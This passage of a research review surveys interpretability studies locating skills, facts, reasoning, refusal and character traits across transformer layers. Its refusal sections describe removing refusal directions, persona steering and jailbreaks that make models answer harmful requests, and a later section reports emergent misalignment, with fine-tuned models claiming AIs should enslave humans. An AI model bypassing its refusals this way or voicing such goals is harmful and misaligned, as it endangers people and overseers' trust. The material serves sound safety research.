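where a correct token with probability p needs log₂(1/p) bits, and the result can't go below zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would need 63 more bits, so it would have memorized 630. Over all the sequences, the model had memorized 3.6 bits per parameter, which is roughly the most it could hold.

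Peng and colleagues then froze everything except one kind of component. They trained that component either on new random sequences or on a new skill, depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. For the last row of the table, they trained a random part of the MLP layers about as large as the query and key weights.

| Component trained | Trainable weights | Accuracy on the new skill | New sequences stored, in bits per trained parameter | Old sequences kept after learning the new skill |
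|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights | 4.2 million | About 91.2% | 1.54 | 54% |
| Value and output weights | 4.2 million | About 91.2% | 2.30 | 19% |
| MLP layers | 15.7 million | 90.5% | 2.80 | 28% |
| Part of the MLP layers | 4.2 million | About 86% | 2.70 | 39% |

Attention weights learned the new skill best, but the MLP layers came within a percentage point when they had almost four times as many weights to train. With the same number of weights, the MLP layers fell about five points behind. The MLP layers were better at learning new sequences, and by a larger margin. They stored more per weight and had more weights, so in total they stored about four and a half times as much as the value and output weights. Every component could learn both the skill and the sequences to some extent.

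The last column is harder to explain. Query-key and value-output weights learned the skill equally well, but training the value-output weights made the model lose far more of its old memories. It lost even more than it did after training the MLP layers, where most of those memories seem to be. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model losing access to its memories, because mixing a few old sequences into training let it keep most of them after value-output training but fewer after MLP training. With the same mixture, it kept 80 percent after query-key training.

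They also tested how learning new sequences affected the old skill. Whichever component they trained, the model could no longer complete a whole breadth-first search, but it sometimes kept part of the skill. When they gave it the correct steps so far and asked only for the next token, it was right 49 percent of the time after MLP training, 23 percent after query-key training and almost never after value-output training.

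The reset test had traced the random sequences mainly to MLP layers, but it suggested that the old skill was held in attention. Peng and colleagues reset one component, retrained the whole model on breadth-first search, and measured how quickly it improved. Every model eventually became nearly perfect again, so only the speed is informative. Recovery was fastest after resetting the MLP layers, slower after resetting the value-output weights, slower still after resetting the query-key weights, and slowest after resetting all the attention weights. MLP layers don't learn searches especially quickly, so the fast recovery after their reset suggests that much of the skill had survived in attention.

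Peng and colleagues found much the same pattern of learning and forgetting when they started with a model that held only half as much as the original. This comparison was useful because the original model was full, which might have forced it to store things in unusual places.

### The same test on a pretrained model

Peng and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. They chose three skills: predicting the output of a short program, turning a conversation into a correctly formatted request to a piece of software, and answering from a passage even when it contradicts what the model has learned. For facts, they used about 15,000 trivia questions.

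| Component trained | Program output | Software requests | Following a passage | New facts learned | Old facts kept after program training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights | 29.4% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 67.2% |
| Value and output weights | 29.2% | 53.5% | 94.5% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| MLP layers | 21.1% | 41.3% | 80.7% | 92.2% | 6.8% |

The contrast is much sharper here than in the small model. Attention weights did better than MLP layers on all three skills, even though MLP layers contain most of a transformer's weights. Query and key weights could hardly learn new facts. But this time there was no size-matched comparison, so some of the MLP layers' lead on facts may come from their size.

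In the small model, value-output training destroyed more old memories than MLP training, but in Qwen, MLP training did more damage. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic skills also draw on stored facts, so practising a skill preserves access to those facts but does not protect facts that the training overwrites. This explanation fits the result they got by mixing in old sequences, but they did not test it in Qwen. Because the result reversed, a developer who wants to remove knowledge and keep skills has reason not to rely on a rule taken from the small model.

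All the skills in these experiments also require the model to find things in its prompt, whether that is a graph, a program, a conversation or a passage. Only attention can move information from one token to another, so we should expect it to matter a great deal for these skills. A skill that involves less searching and more calculation might depend less on attention.

### Warming up on brackets and sorting

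*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from an experiment that trained skills before facts. The models trained first on abstract data produced by simple rules, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists and sequences with the duplicates removed, and then on ordinary text or code. This short warm-up made the later training more efficient.

To see which weights carried the benefit, Jiang and colleagues kept only the attention weights or only the MLP weights from the warm-up, reset the other kind to random values, and then trained the whole model as usual. In one test, two-layer models had to find one of 30 labelled values in the prompt. Without a warm-up, they were right 11 percent of the time. After a warm-up on removing duplicates, keeping all the weights gave 19 percent accuracy, while keeping only the attention weights gave 89 percent.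 The warm-up had evidently left something useful in the attention weights but something unhelpful in the MLP weights.

In most of these small tests, the benefit came from the attention weights. The exception was adding long numbers written with their digits reversed. The best warm-up for this task used a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Keeping all the weights raised accuracy from 76 percent without a warm-up to 91 percent, but keeping only the MLP weights lowered it to 71 percent. The useful structure for this skill seems to have depended on the attention and MLP weights together.

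Jiang and colleagues then used larger models and more realistic data. Keeping only attention helped most with code that had no comments or documentation, while keeping only the MLP layers helped most with ordinary text. Keeping everything worked best for code mixed with documentation and for mathematics problems written in words.

Brackets and sorted lists contain no facts about the world, so the MLP layers must have learned something else that is useful for language. The result therefore doesn't simply match the familiar division, with skills in attention and facts in MLP layers. Models that kept only their MLP layers also did better on a test of grammar, which may be a clue to what those layers learned. On web text, these models needed 42 percent of the usual data to reach the same accuracy in predicting text, compared with 55 percent for models that kept everything.

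The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, so it depended on how the weights were arranged and not only on their size. The experiment shows which weights make a good starting point for further training, but the finished model's skills might be elsewhere.

### Does reasoning sit deeper than knowledge?

Another common claim is that the lower layers of a network hold knowledge and the higher layers do the reasoning. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) argued for this in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* by giving models the same questions with two sets of instructions. In the "fast" condition, the model had to answer with only a single letter. In the "slow" condition, it had to think through the problem at length before answering.

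They then compared the model's internal vectors in the two conditions, layer by layer, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = (K₁ · K₂) / (|K₁| |K₂|)

K₁ is a table of how similar each vector is to every other vector in the fast condition, and K₂ is the same table for the slow condition, both after subtracting the average vector. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing by the sizes of the tables puts the score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two conditions arrange the vectors in the same pattern.

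In Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, the scores stayed level through the lower layers and then fell in the higher ones. Yang and colleagues concluded that both conditions retrieve knowledge in the lower layers, and that slow thinking adds reasoning in the higher layers.

This is a lot to infer from a similarity score. Yang and colleagues measured only the tokens of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. Since a token's vector can't depend on later text, the question's vectors could differ only because the instructions before it differed. Any two sets of instructions, such as one asking for a formal answer and one for a casual answer, might produce the same curve, but the paper reports no such comparison. Similarity in the lower layers also doesn't show that they retrieve knowledge, since they may just be processing the same question in the same way. And because Yang and colleagues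 changed nothing inside the models, the result is only a correlation between depth and a difference in prompts.

A newer study, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a more complicated pattern. It trained a linear probe at every layer of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each probe had to predict the correct option in a multiple-choice question from the vector at the last token before the answer. Two question sets tested scientific and biomedical facts, and two tested logic and mathematics.

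For the factual questions, the probes improved through the middle and late layers. This gives little support to the idea that knowledge is stored in the early layers, but it doesn't refute it, because a model could look up a fact early and match it to an answer option much later. Hochman and colleagues' results, compared with Gao's logit lens readings, suggest a similar delay.

On logic and mathematics, the probes in Llama and OLMo scored about the same as always guessing the most common option. They clearly did better only in Qwen, from about layer 20, reaching 46 percent on logic and 35 percent on mathematics, against 28 and 24 percent for guessing. The probes couldn't read the answer reliably at any layer of the other two models, so the study can't show that those models reason in higher layers. The models may not have worked out the answer yet, or the answer may have been in a form that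 a linear probe can't read.

Wang and colleagues first used one prompt template for factual questions and another for reasoning questions, so a difference between the two groups might have come from the wording around the question. To check this, they ran every set of questions with both templates. The factual answers remained easier to read either way, so the templates can't fully explain the gap. But the test covered only two templates, and the wrong options in the reasoning questions may have been harder to tell apart from the right ones.

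Another of their tests was sensitive to a small change in wording. They ranked 24 sets of questions by how many entries in the lower layers' vectors were close to zero. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.37. Neither version showed a significant difference between knowledge and reasoning.

Wang and colleagues did no patching or ablation, and they describe their results as associations. They cite earlier causal studies that linked upper layers to arithmetic and some multi-step problems, so the claim about depth has other support. But function vectors fit that claim poorly, because in GPT-J they work well at layer 9, just above layers 3 to 8, where MEMIT edits facts. The model seems to select a task and look up a fact in nearby layers, but at different tokens and largely with different components.

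Longer reasoning may also not be located at a particular height in the network. When Yang and colleagues let models write out their thinking, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21 to 40 percentage points. Each word a model writes goes back in at the bottom of the network and passes through every layer, so a model that reasons for several hundred words uses every layer, including the lower ones, several hundred times.

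## Which layers decide whether a model refuses a request?

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream can switch chat models between answering a request and refusing it, much as a function vector can switch a language model from one task to another. But a refusal involves at least three steps: recognising that the request is harmful, choosing to refuse, and wording the refusal. Later studies have tried to find which layers carry out each step and how much of the process one direction can explain.

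### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. They did this at each layer and for each of the last few tokens in the prompt, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested these on requests they had set aside. Removing a good candidate would stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless ones, with as little other change as possible. They used the best candidate as the model's refusal direction. In Llama 3 8B, it came from layer 12 of 32.

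Removing the direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests they would normally have refused, which suggests that refusal depends on it. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, so it is also enough to cause a refusal.

This is good evidence that the direction matters, but much weaker evidence about the role of layer 12. The usual test, also used in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), removes the direction from every layer at once. If the model stops refusing, it needed the direction somewhere, but the test doesn't show in which layer. Adding the direction does involve a single layer, but the best layer for steering isn't necessarily where a behaviour originates.

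It was also unclear what the direction represented. The models refused most of the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 to collect harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused.

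In a chat model's prompt, a few marker tokens come between the user's request and the reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the vector at the last token of the request with the vector at the last marker token. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer were close to other harmful requests. At the last marker, they were closer to the harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused were close to other harmless requests at the first position and closer to refused harmful requests at the second. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the second mainly whether the model is about to refuse it.

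Zhao and colleagues took a difference of means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse, so they needed another test to show that the directions do different things. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. It should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

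When asked whether a request about making a cake could hurt anyone, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". This makes sense if the refusal direction mostly makes words of refusal, such as "No", more likely. It would be very odd if the direction represented harm, because adding it made the model deny that a bomb could hurt anyone.

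The harm signal also persisted when models stopped refusing. Training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed the signal, and some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector for Qwen2. It correctly classified 75 percent of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this task. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harm and refusal directions, so that recognising harm is more likely to lead to a refusal.

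Models probably also represent harm with more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* reports related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm, and finds that directions taken from late in pretraining can modestly steer the finished chat model. Models therefore seem to develop some recognition of harm before they are trained to refuse.

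These results separate recognition from refusal by token position, not by depth. The last token of the prompt comes after the last token of the request, but both pass through the same layers. Zhao and colleagues averaged over the middle layers when they compared positions, so their comparison can't show whether recognition happens in earlier layers than refusal.

### Recognition and refusal by depth

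COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) directly measured the depth of refusal in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers and 20 billion parameters. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

By layer 7, probes could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with 91 percent accuracy, but the refusal decision did not settle until around layer 20. Steering worked best at layers 12 to 17, where it could both cause and suppress refusals. Later layers were harder to steer, and steering the last layer had no effect.

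COAI Research calls the distance between layers 7 and 20 the "knowing-acting gap", but the probe result alone doesn't show that the model has recognised harm by layer 7. A probe could score well by picking up words such as "poison", which are more common in harmful requests. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* also warns about such superficial cues and recommends testing probes on prompts unlike those in their training data.

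The better evidence comes from features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusal, so the model was using them. Adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strengths. They seem to be necessary for refusal, but they aren't sufficient to produce it.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding their harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless requests. The results may differ because a direction averaged over many requests captures more than the selected features do. The studies also used different models, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement concerns refusal in general or only the methods.

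The COAI results locate refusal by layer but don't show whether particular experts specialise in it. Steering was also much less effective with the model's normal chat formatting, so the strongest steering results may not describe the model as people ordinarily use it.

### Several directions that cause refusal

Arditi and colleagues chose one direction per model, but other directions might have worked too. To look for them, Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to train directions that met much the same requirements. They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions whose mixtures would also work:

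r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

Each b is one of the perpendicular directions, and each λ is a weight that can't be negative. The possible mixtures form a cone. For example, if b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. The vector (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it and should also control refusal, while (−1, 0) lies outside.

Researchers found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

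Two perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. If a later layer reads b₁ and writes b₂ in response, removing b₁ also weakens b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference between the difference-of-means direction and a perpendicular one. They therefore added the stricter requirement that removing one direction must leave the strength of the other almost unchanged in every layer.

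Several directions passed, although each additional one affected refusal less. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they contribute separately. Gradient descent may still find directions that affect refusal when researchers intervene on them but play no part in ordinary refusals, like the unused pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. A further test made this less likely for one direction by showing that changing the prompt alone could weaken it.

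The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found are good evidence against a single refusal direction, but they don't add much about which layers matter. The researchers trained their directions at the layer that had supplied the original one, so the cones describe the shape of refusal at a layer already chosen.

### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. They may decline a question because it is incomplete, asks for something they can't do, or treats them as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concern missing information or the model's limitations, and one covers harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

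Each kind of refusal had its own difference-of-means direction. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the others.

But adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. How it refused depended on the direction. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob with several styles of refusal.

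Some of that similarity comes from the strength of the steering. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse over 90 percent of both harmful and harmless requests, which leaves little room for differences. Weaker steering produced the same trade-off, although refusals rose more gradually with some of the non-safety directions.

Removing the safety direction showed a clearer difference. Safety refusals largely stopped, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the non-safety groups. Removing a direction built from all eleven kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly. Sparse autoencoders showed that the kinds of refusal shared a small core of features and that each also had its own, which may explain the difference. The single direction found in 2024 seems to capture much of what safety refusals have in common,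 but less of what leads a model to say that a question is incomplete.

Joad and colleagues also had to use different layers for different tests. In Llama, they removed directions taken from layer 12 but steered at layer 16. They worked at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma and layer 14 of 32 in Qwen. The best token also varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, reads the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama 3.1 8B. Studies may report different locations partly because they measure them differently.

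### Deciding to refuse and wording the refusal

If styles of refusal have their own features, the layers that determine a refusal's wording might differ from those that determine whether the model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. It compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model.

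At layer 20, the direction for refusing harmful requests was about 75 degrees from the direction for refusing questions about the system prompt. Removing 250 features linked to harm reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of system-prompt questions at 100 percent. Removing features linked to system-prompt questions reduced refusals of those questions from 100 to 35 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent. But after the second removal, the model mostly gave vaguer deflections instead of formal refusals and didn't reveal much more.

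Khindkar and Povarova then removed harm features at each layer and scored the model's compliance from 0 to 5. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. At layer 31, the removal also raised compliance with system-prompt questions by 0.65. When the model refused harmful requests, it now warned that they were dangerous instead of stating that it could not help. They suggest that layer 31 is involved in producing the language of a refusal, whatever the reason for it.

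Layer 20 also affects wording. Adding the harm direction there still left the model refusing most questions about its system prompt, but made words such as "harmful" and "illegal" about four times as common, rising from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same size gave at most 2.16. The information that determines the wording must therefore be in usable form by layer 20, even if later layers turn it into words. Layers 25, 28 and 31 were less suitable for this experiment because the model's output broke down at lower steering strengths.

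With only 10 to 20 prompts in each removal test, the difference between 0.85 and 0.75 means very little. The effect at layer 9 may be small because the model hasn't yet identified the harm, or because the chosen features represent it poorly at that depth. The second direction's role is also uncertain. The paper links it mainly to detecting the kind of request, while *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal account of the Gemma work, describes one of the two directions as mostly about vocabulary. The experiments give better evidence that this model separates kinds of refusal by its middle layers than that it has a separate wording stage at layer 31.

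### A persona gate in the later layers

Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a model can compute a refusal but not express it when it takes on a compliant persona. To get a persona direction, they took the difference between a model's average vectors under instructions to be compliant and under opposite instructions. They then added this direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers).

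On 313 harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. It didn't simply start helping, though. The researchers classed 42 percent of its replies as getting past refusal and 56 percent as degenerate, a label that covers incoherent text. They then removed the persona direction at one layer at a time to see where refusal would return:

| Intervention | Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals in Qwen2.5 7B |
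|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Removing the direction at layer 18 had almost no effect. Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate in a narrow band around layers 20 to 22, after the model has computed the refusal.

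The band depends heavily on where Zhong and Li added the persona signal. They added it at layer 20, so removing it at layer 18 had no effect because the signal was not there yet, and removing it at layer 20 just undid the addition. The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. They suggest that the signal has not yet had most of its effect by layer 22, but that much of its effect has passed into other parts of the vector by layer 24. If Zhong and Li had added the signal at layer 10, they might have found an earlier band.

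Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction while the persona signal was present. In Llama, adding it at layer 14 raised the refusal rate to only 2.6 percent, while adding it at layer 22 raised it to 42.8 percent. This is consistent with a gate after layer 14. But with the addition at layer 14, nearly all the replies counted as getting past refusal even though they contained almost no harmful information. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main conclusion on the results of removing the persona.

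The persona direction may also partly cancel the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so they are far from opposite, but a strong enough push along one would still move the vector somewhat against the other.

A strong persona signal in the later layers can evidently stop refusals. It is less certain whether ordinary refusals depend on a persona. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction from OLMo-3 changed only 1 of 100 decisions, while removing a direction linked to the model's judgement of the request changed 12, and removing random directions changed none. OLMo-3 is a different model, and its persona direction may not match the one for compliance, but the result is some reason to doubt that every refusal depends on a persona.

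*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) derived a persona direction from role-play attacks, and in Llama 3.1 8B its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was +0.65. Even in the same model, a persona created by role-play and one created by instructions to comply seem to be quite different signals.

### Is refusal repeated across layers?

Researchers can often detect refusal in many layers, but those layers don't necessarily each compute it separately. For example, layers 15 and 25 may just carry a signal from layer 12.

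The original direction seems to have many such near-copies. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several difference-of-means directions, taken from different layers, worked no better than removing one. *Single Direction vs Low Rank Refusal in Small LLMs* reports that in Qwen 1.8B the direction changes a lot between early layers and settles from about layer 14 of 24.

There is also some evidence of real backups. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Prakash and others found refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. This resembles the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues saw with facts. Features that switch on after a loss seem more like backups than like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues described. Backups could also help explain why Gemma still refused 55 percent of harmful requests after losing 250 harm features at layer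 20, although those 250 may not have included all the relevant features.

### Other languages and other architectures

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that the original result came from English prompts. A 2025 comparison of 14 languages found that a refusal direction taken from one language transferred almost perfectly to the others, if the model reliably refused harmful requests in the source language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) also tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B.

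Results in Belarusian were similar to those in English. The model complied with 25 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, and adding the English refusal direction reduced this to 1 percent. In Bashkir and Tajik, it complied with about 90 percent, and the same addition reduced this only to a little over 40 percent. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had little reliable effect in any of the four languages. This would be expected if the model rarely refuses in Bashkir and Tajik, because the difference between its responses to harmful and harmless prompts would then have little to do with refusal.

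The harm signal was also weaker. Ivanova scored how cleanly the model's vectors separated harmful from harmless requests, where 1 means tight, distant clusters and about 0 means overlapping ones. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. These differences concern the signal's strength and direction. Ivanova plotted the clusters only at layer 30 of 48, so the plot can't show whether the signal appears at a different depth in some languages.

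Models that aren't transformers may relate persona to refusal differently. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* measured the cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions at three layers in each model. It ranged from −0.49 to +0.02 in three non-transformers and from +0.58 to +0.82 in two transformers, so the sign depended more on the architecture than on the layer. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a non-transformer, strengthening refusal reduced the success rate of role-play attacks to 38 percent, and removing the persona direction as well reduced it to 17.5 percent.

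The table gives the main locations as fractions of each network's depth, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The fractions are approximate because some researchers count layers from zero. Whether a request is harmful can be detected fairly early, and most of the directions that control refusal come from between about 0.4 and 0.7. Wording and persona seem to matter at higher layers, but that evidence is based on fewer layers and, for persona, depends on where the researchers added the signal.

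| Study | Model | Fraction of depth | What the study measured there |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAI Research | gpt-oss-20b | 0.29 | Recognising harm: a probe reads it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Middle layers | Recognising harm and choosing to refuse, separated by token position |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | Choosing to refuse: source of the selected direction |
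| Joad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.38 and 0.50 | Choosing to refuse: removing and adding directions |
| Joad and colleagues | Qwen 7B | 0.44 | Choosing to refuse: removing and adding directions |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | Choosing to refuse: two kinds of refusal separate |
| COAI Research | gpt-oss-20b | 0.50–0.71 | Choosing to refuse: steering works best |
| *Single Direction vs Low Rank Refusal in Small LLMs* | Qwen 1.8B | 0.58 and above | Choosing to refuse: the direction settles |
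| Ivanova | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.63 | Recognising harm: separation compared across languages |
| Zhong and Li | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63–0.69 | Expressing the refusal: removing an added persona restores it |
| Zhong and Li | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71–0.79 | Expressing the refusal: removing an added persona restores it |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | Wording the refusal: removing harm features changes it |
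| COAI Research | gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | Choosing to refuse: the decision settles |

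## Where do character traits and other general tendencies sit?

Flattery, malice and dishonesty come in degrees, which makes them harder to count than refusals, so researchers mostly have another language model score them. By those scores, they can steer many traits using a single direction for each, much as they can with refusal. Steering usually works best in the middle layers of the network or somewhat later. Finding the weights responsible has been much harder.

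### From a description to a vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions built from a written description of a trait, such as flattery, malice or a habit of making things up. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits:

1. Write instructions telling the model to show the trait, and other instructions telling it not to.
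2. Ask the same questions under both. One question for malice is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. At each layer, average the residual stream over the tokens of the model's replies, and subtract the average for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it.

This is the familiar difference of means, computed from the model's replies rather than the prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used five pairs of instructions and 20 questions per trait, and kept another 20 questions for testing. Its base models couldn't follow instructions, so the paper described a character called Alex and had the models continue the text.

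The method gives a vector for every layer. Researchers choose between them by steering at each candidate layer with increasing strength and comparing the scores. In Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues found that the best layers for different traits were close together, most often layer 20 of 36. *PERSONA* (2026) tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28, and layer 20 worked best for eight of ten personality traits. The best layer could be a few layers away, since the test skipped those in between. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) picks a separate layer for each trait in Llama 3 8B.

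Zeng and colleagues could strengthen 28 of the 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Flattery, exaggeration and making things up increased most. Many of the others, including empathy and resourcefulness, were already strong and hardly changed. Those traits may still have a direction, because the experiment only tried to strengthen traits, and one that already scores 90 out of 100 has little room to rise.

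The model gpt-oss-20b refused to write malicious replies, so there was nothing to average into a malice vector. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version did work on the original model, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. Failure to extract a vector is therefore poor evidence that a model can't represent the trait.

### The assistant character

Post-training teaches a model to play one character in particular, the helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its middle-layer vectors for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

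In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and analyst. The default character was close to the reviewer and analyst end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average vector for the default character minus the average for all the roles the model had fully adopted.

The axis measures how close a model is to its usual character, not how good the character it is playing is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Qwen's position on the axis after one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers less common. The models occasionally refused but mostly gave harmless advice instead, so the axis is not just the refusal direction.

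Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about code or writing. They drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature, although the "users" were themselves language models. To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h′ = h − u × min(h · u − τ, 0)

Here u is the axis, rescaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If u is (1, 0) and τ is 5, the vector (2, 7) becomes (5, 7), while (6, 7) stays the same. Unlike ordinary steering, capping has no effect while the model is in its normal range.

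Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best choices were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, well after the middle layer used to map the roles. With these settings, harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, which means that many would still succeed with it. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests, which may slightly inflate the result.

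Part of the axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along it, the text increasingly described helpful people such as therapists and consultants. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from characters learned in pretraining.

### Broad malice from narrow training

A developer can also change a model's character by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, an effect they first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while none of the original model's were. The rate was about 50 percent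 for GPT-4.1.

The same code had no such effect when the requests explicitly asked for security flaws, for example to use in teaching. The effect apparently depended on the intent that the answers implied, as well as on the code.

Becoming malicious is also evidently different from losing the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models that became malicious after training on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, and training models to comply with harmful requests did not make them broadly malicious.

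Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately trained misaligned models had similar directions for misalignment, and that a direction from one could suppress the behaviour in another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such models also share components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they patched the output of each attention head into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model along the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies, one at layer 18 and two at layer 21 of 36.

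Replacing the outputs of the top five attention heads with the original model's outputs reduced misaligned answers from 51 to 13 percent in the financial model, from 42 to 11 percent in the sports model, and from 39 to 23 percent in the medical model. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers made much less difference. The test used only nine prompts, and all three models started from the same weights, so we can't tell from it whether other model families would use similar heads.

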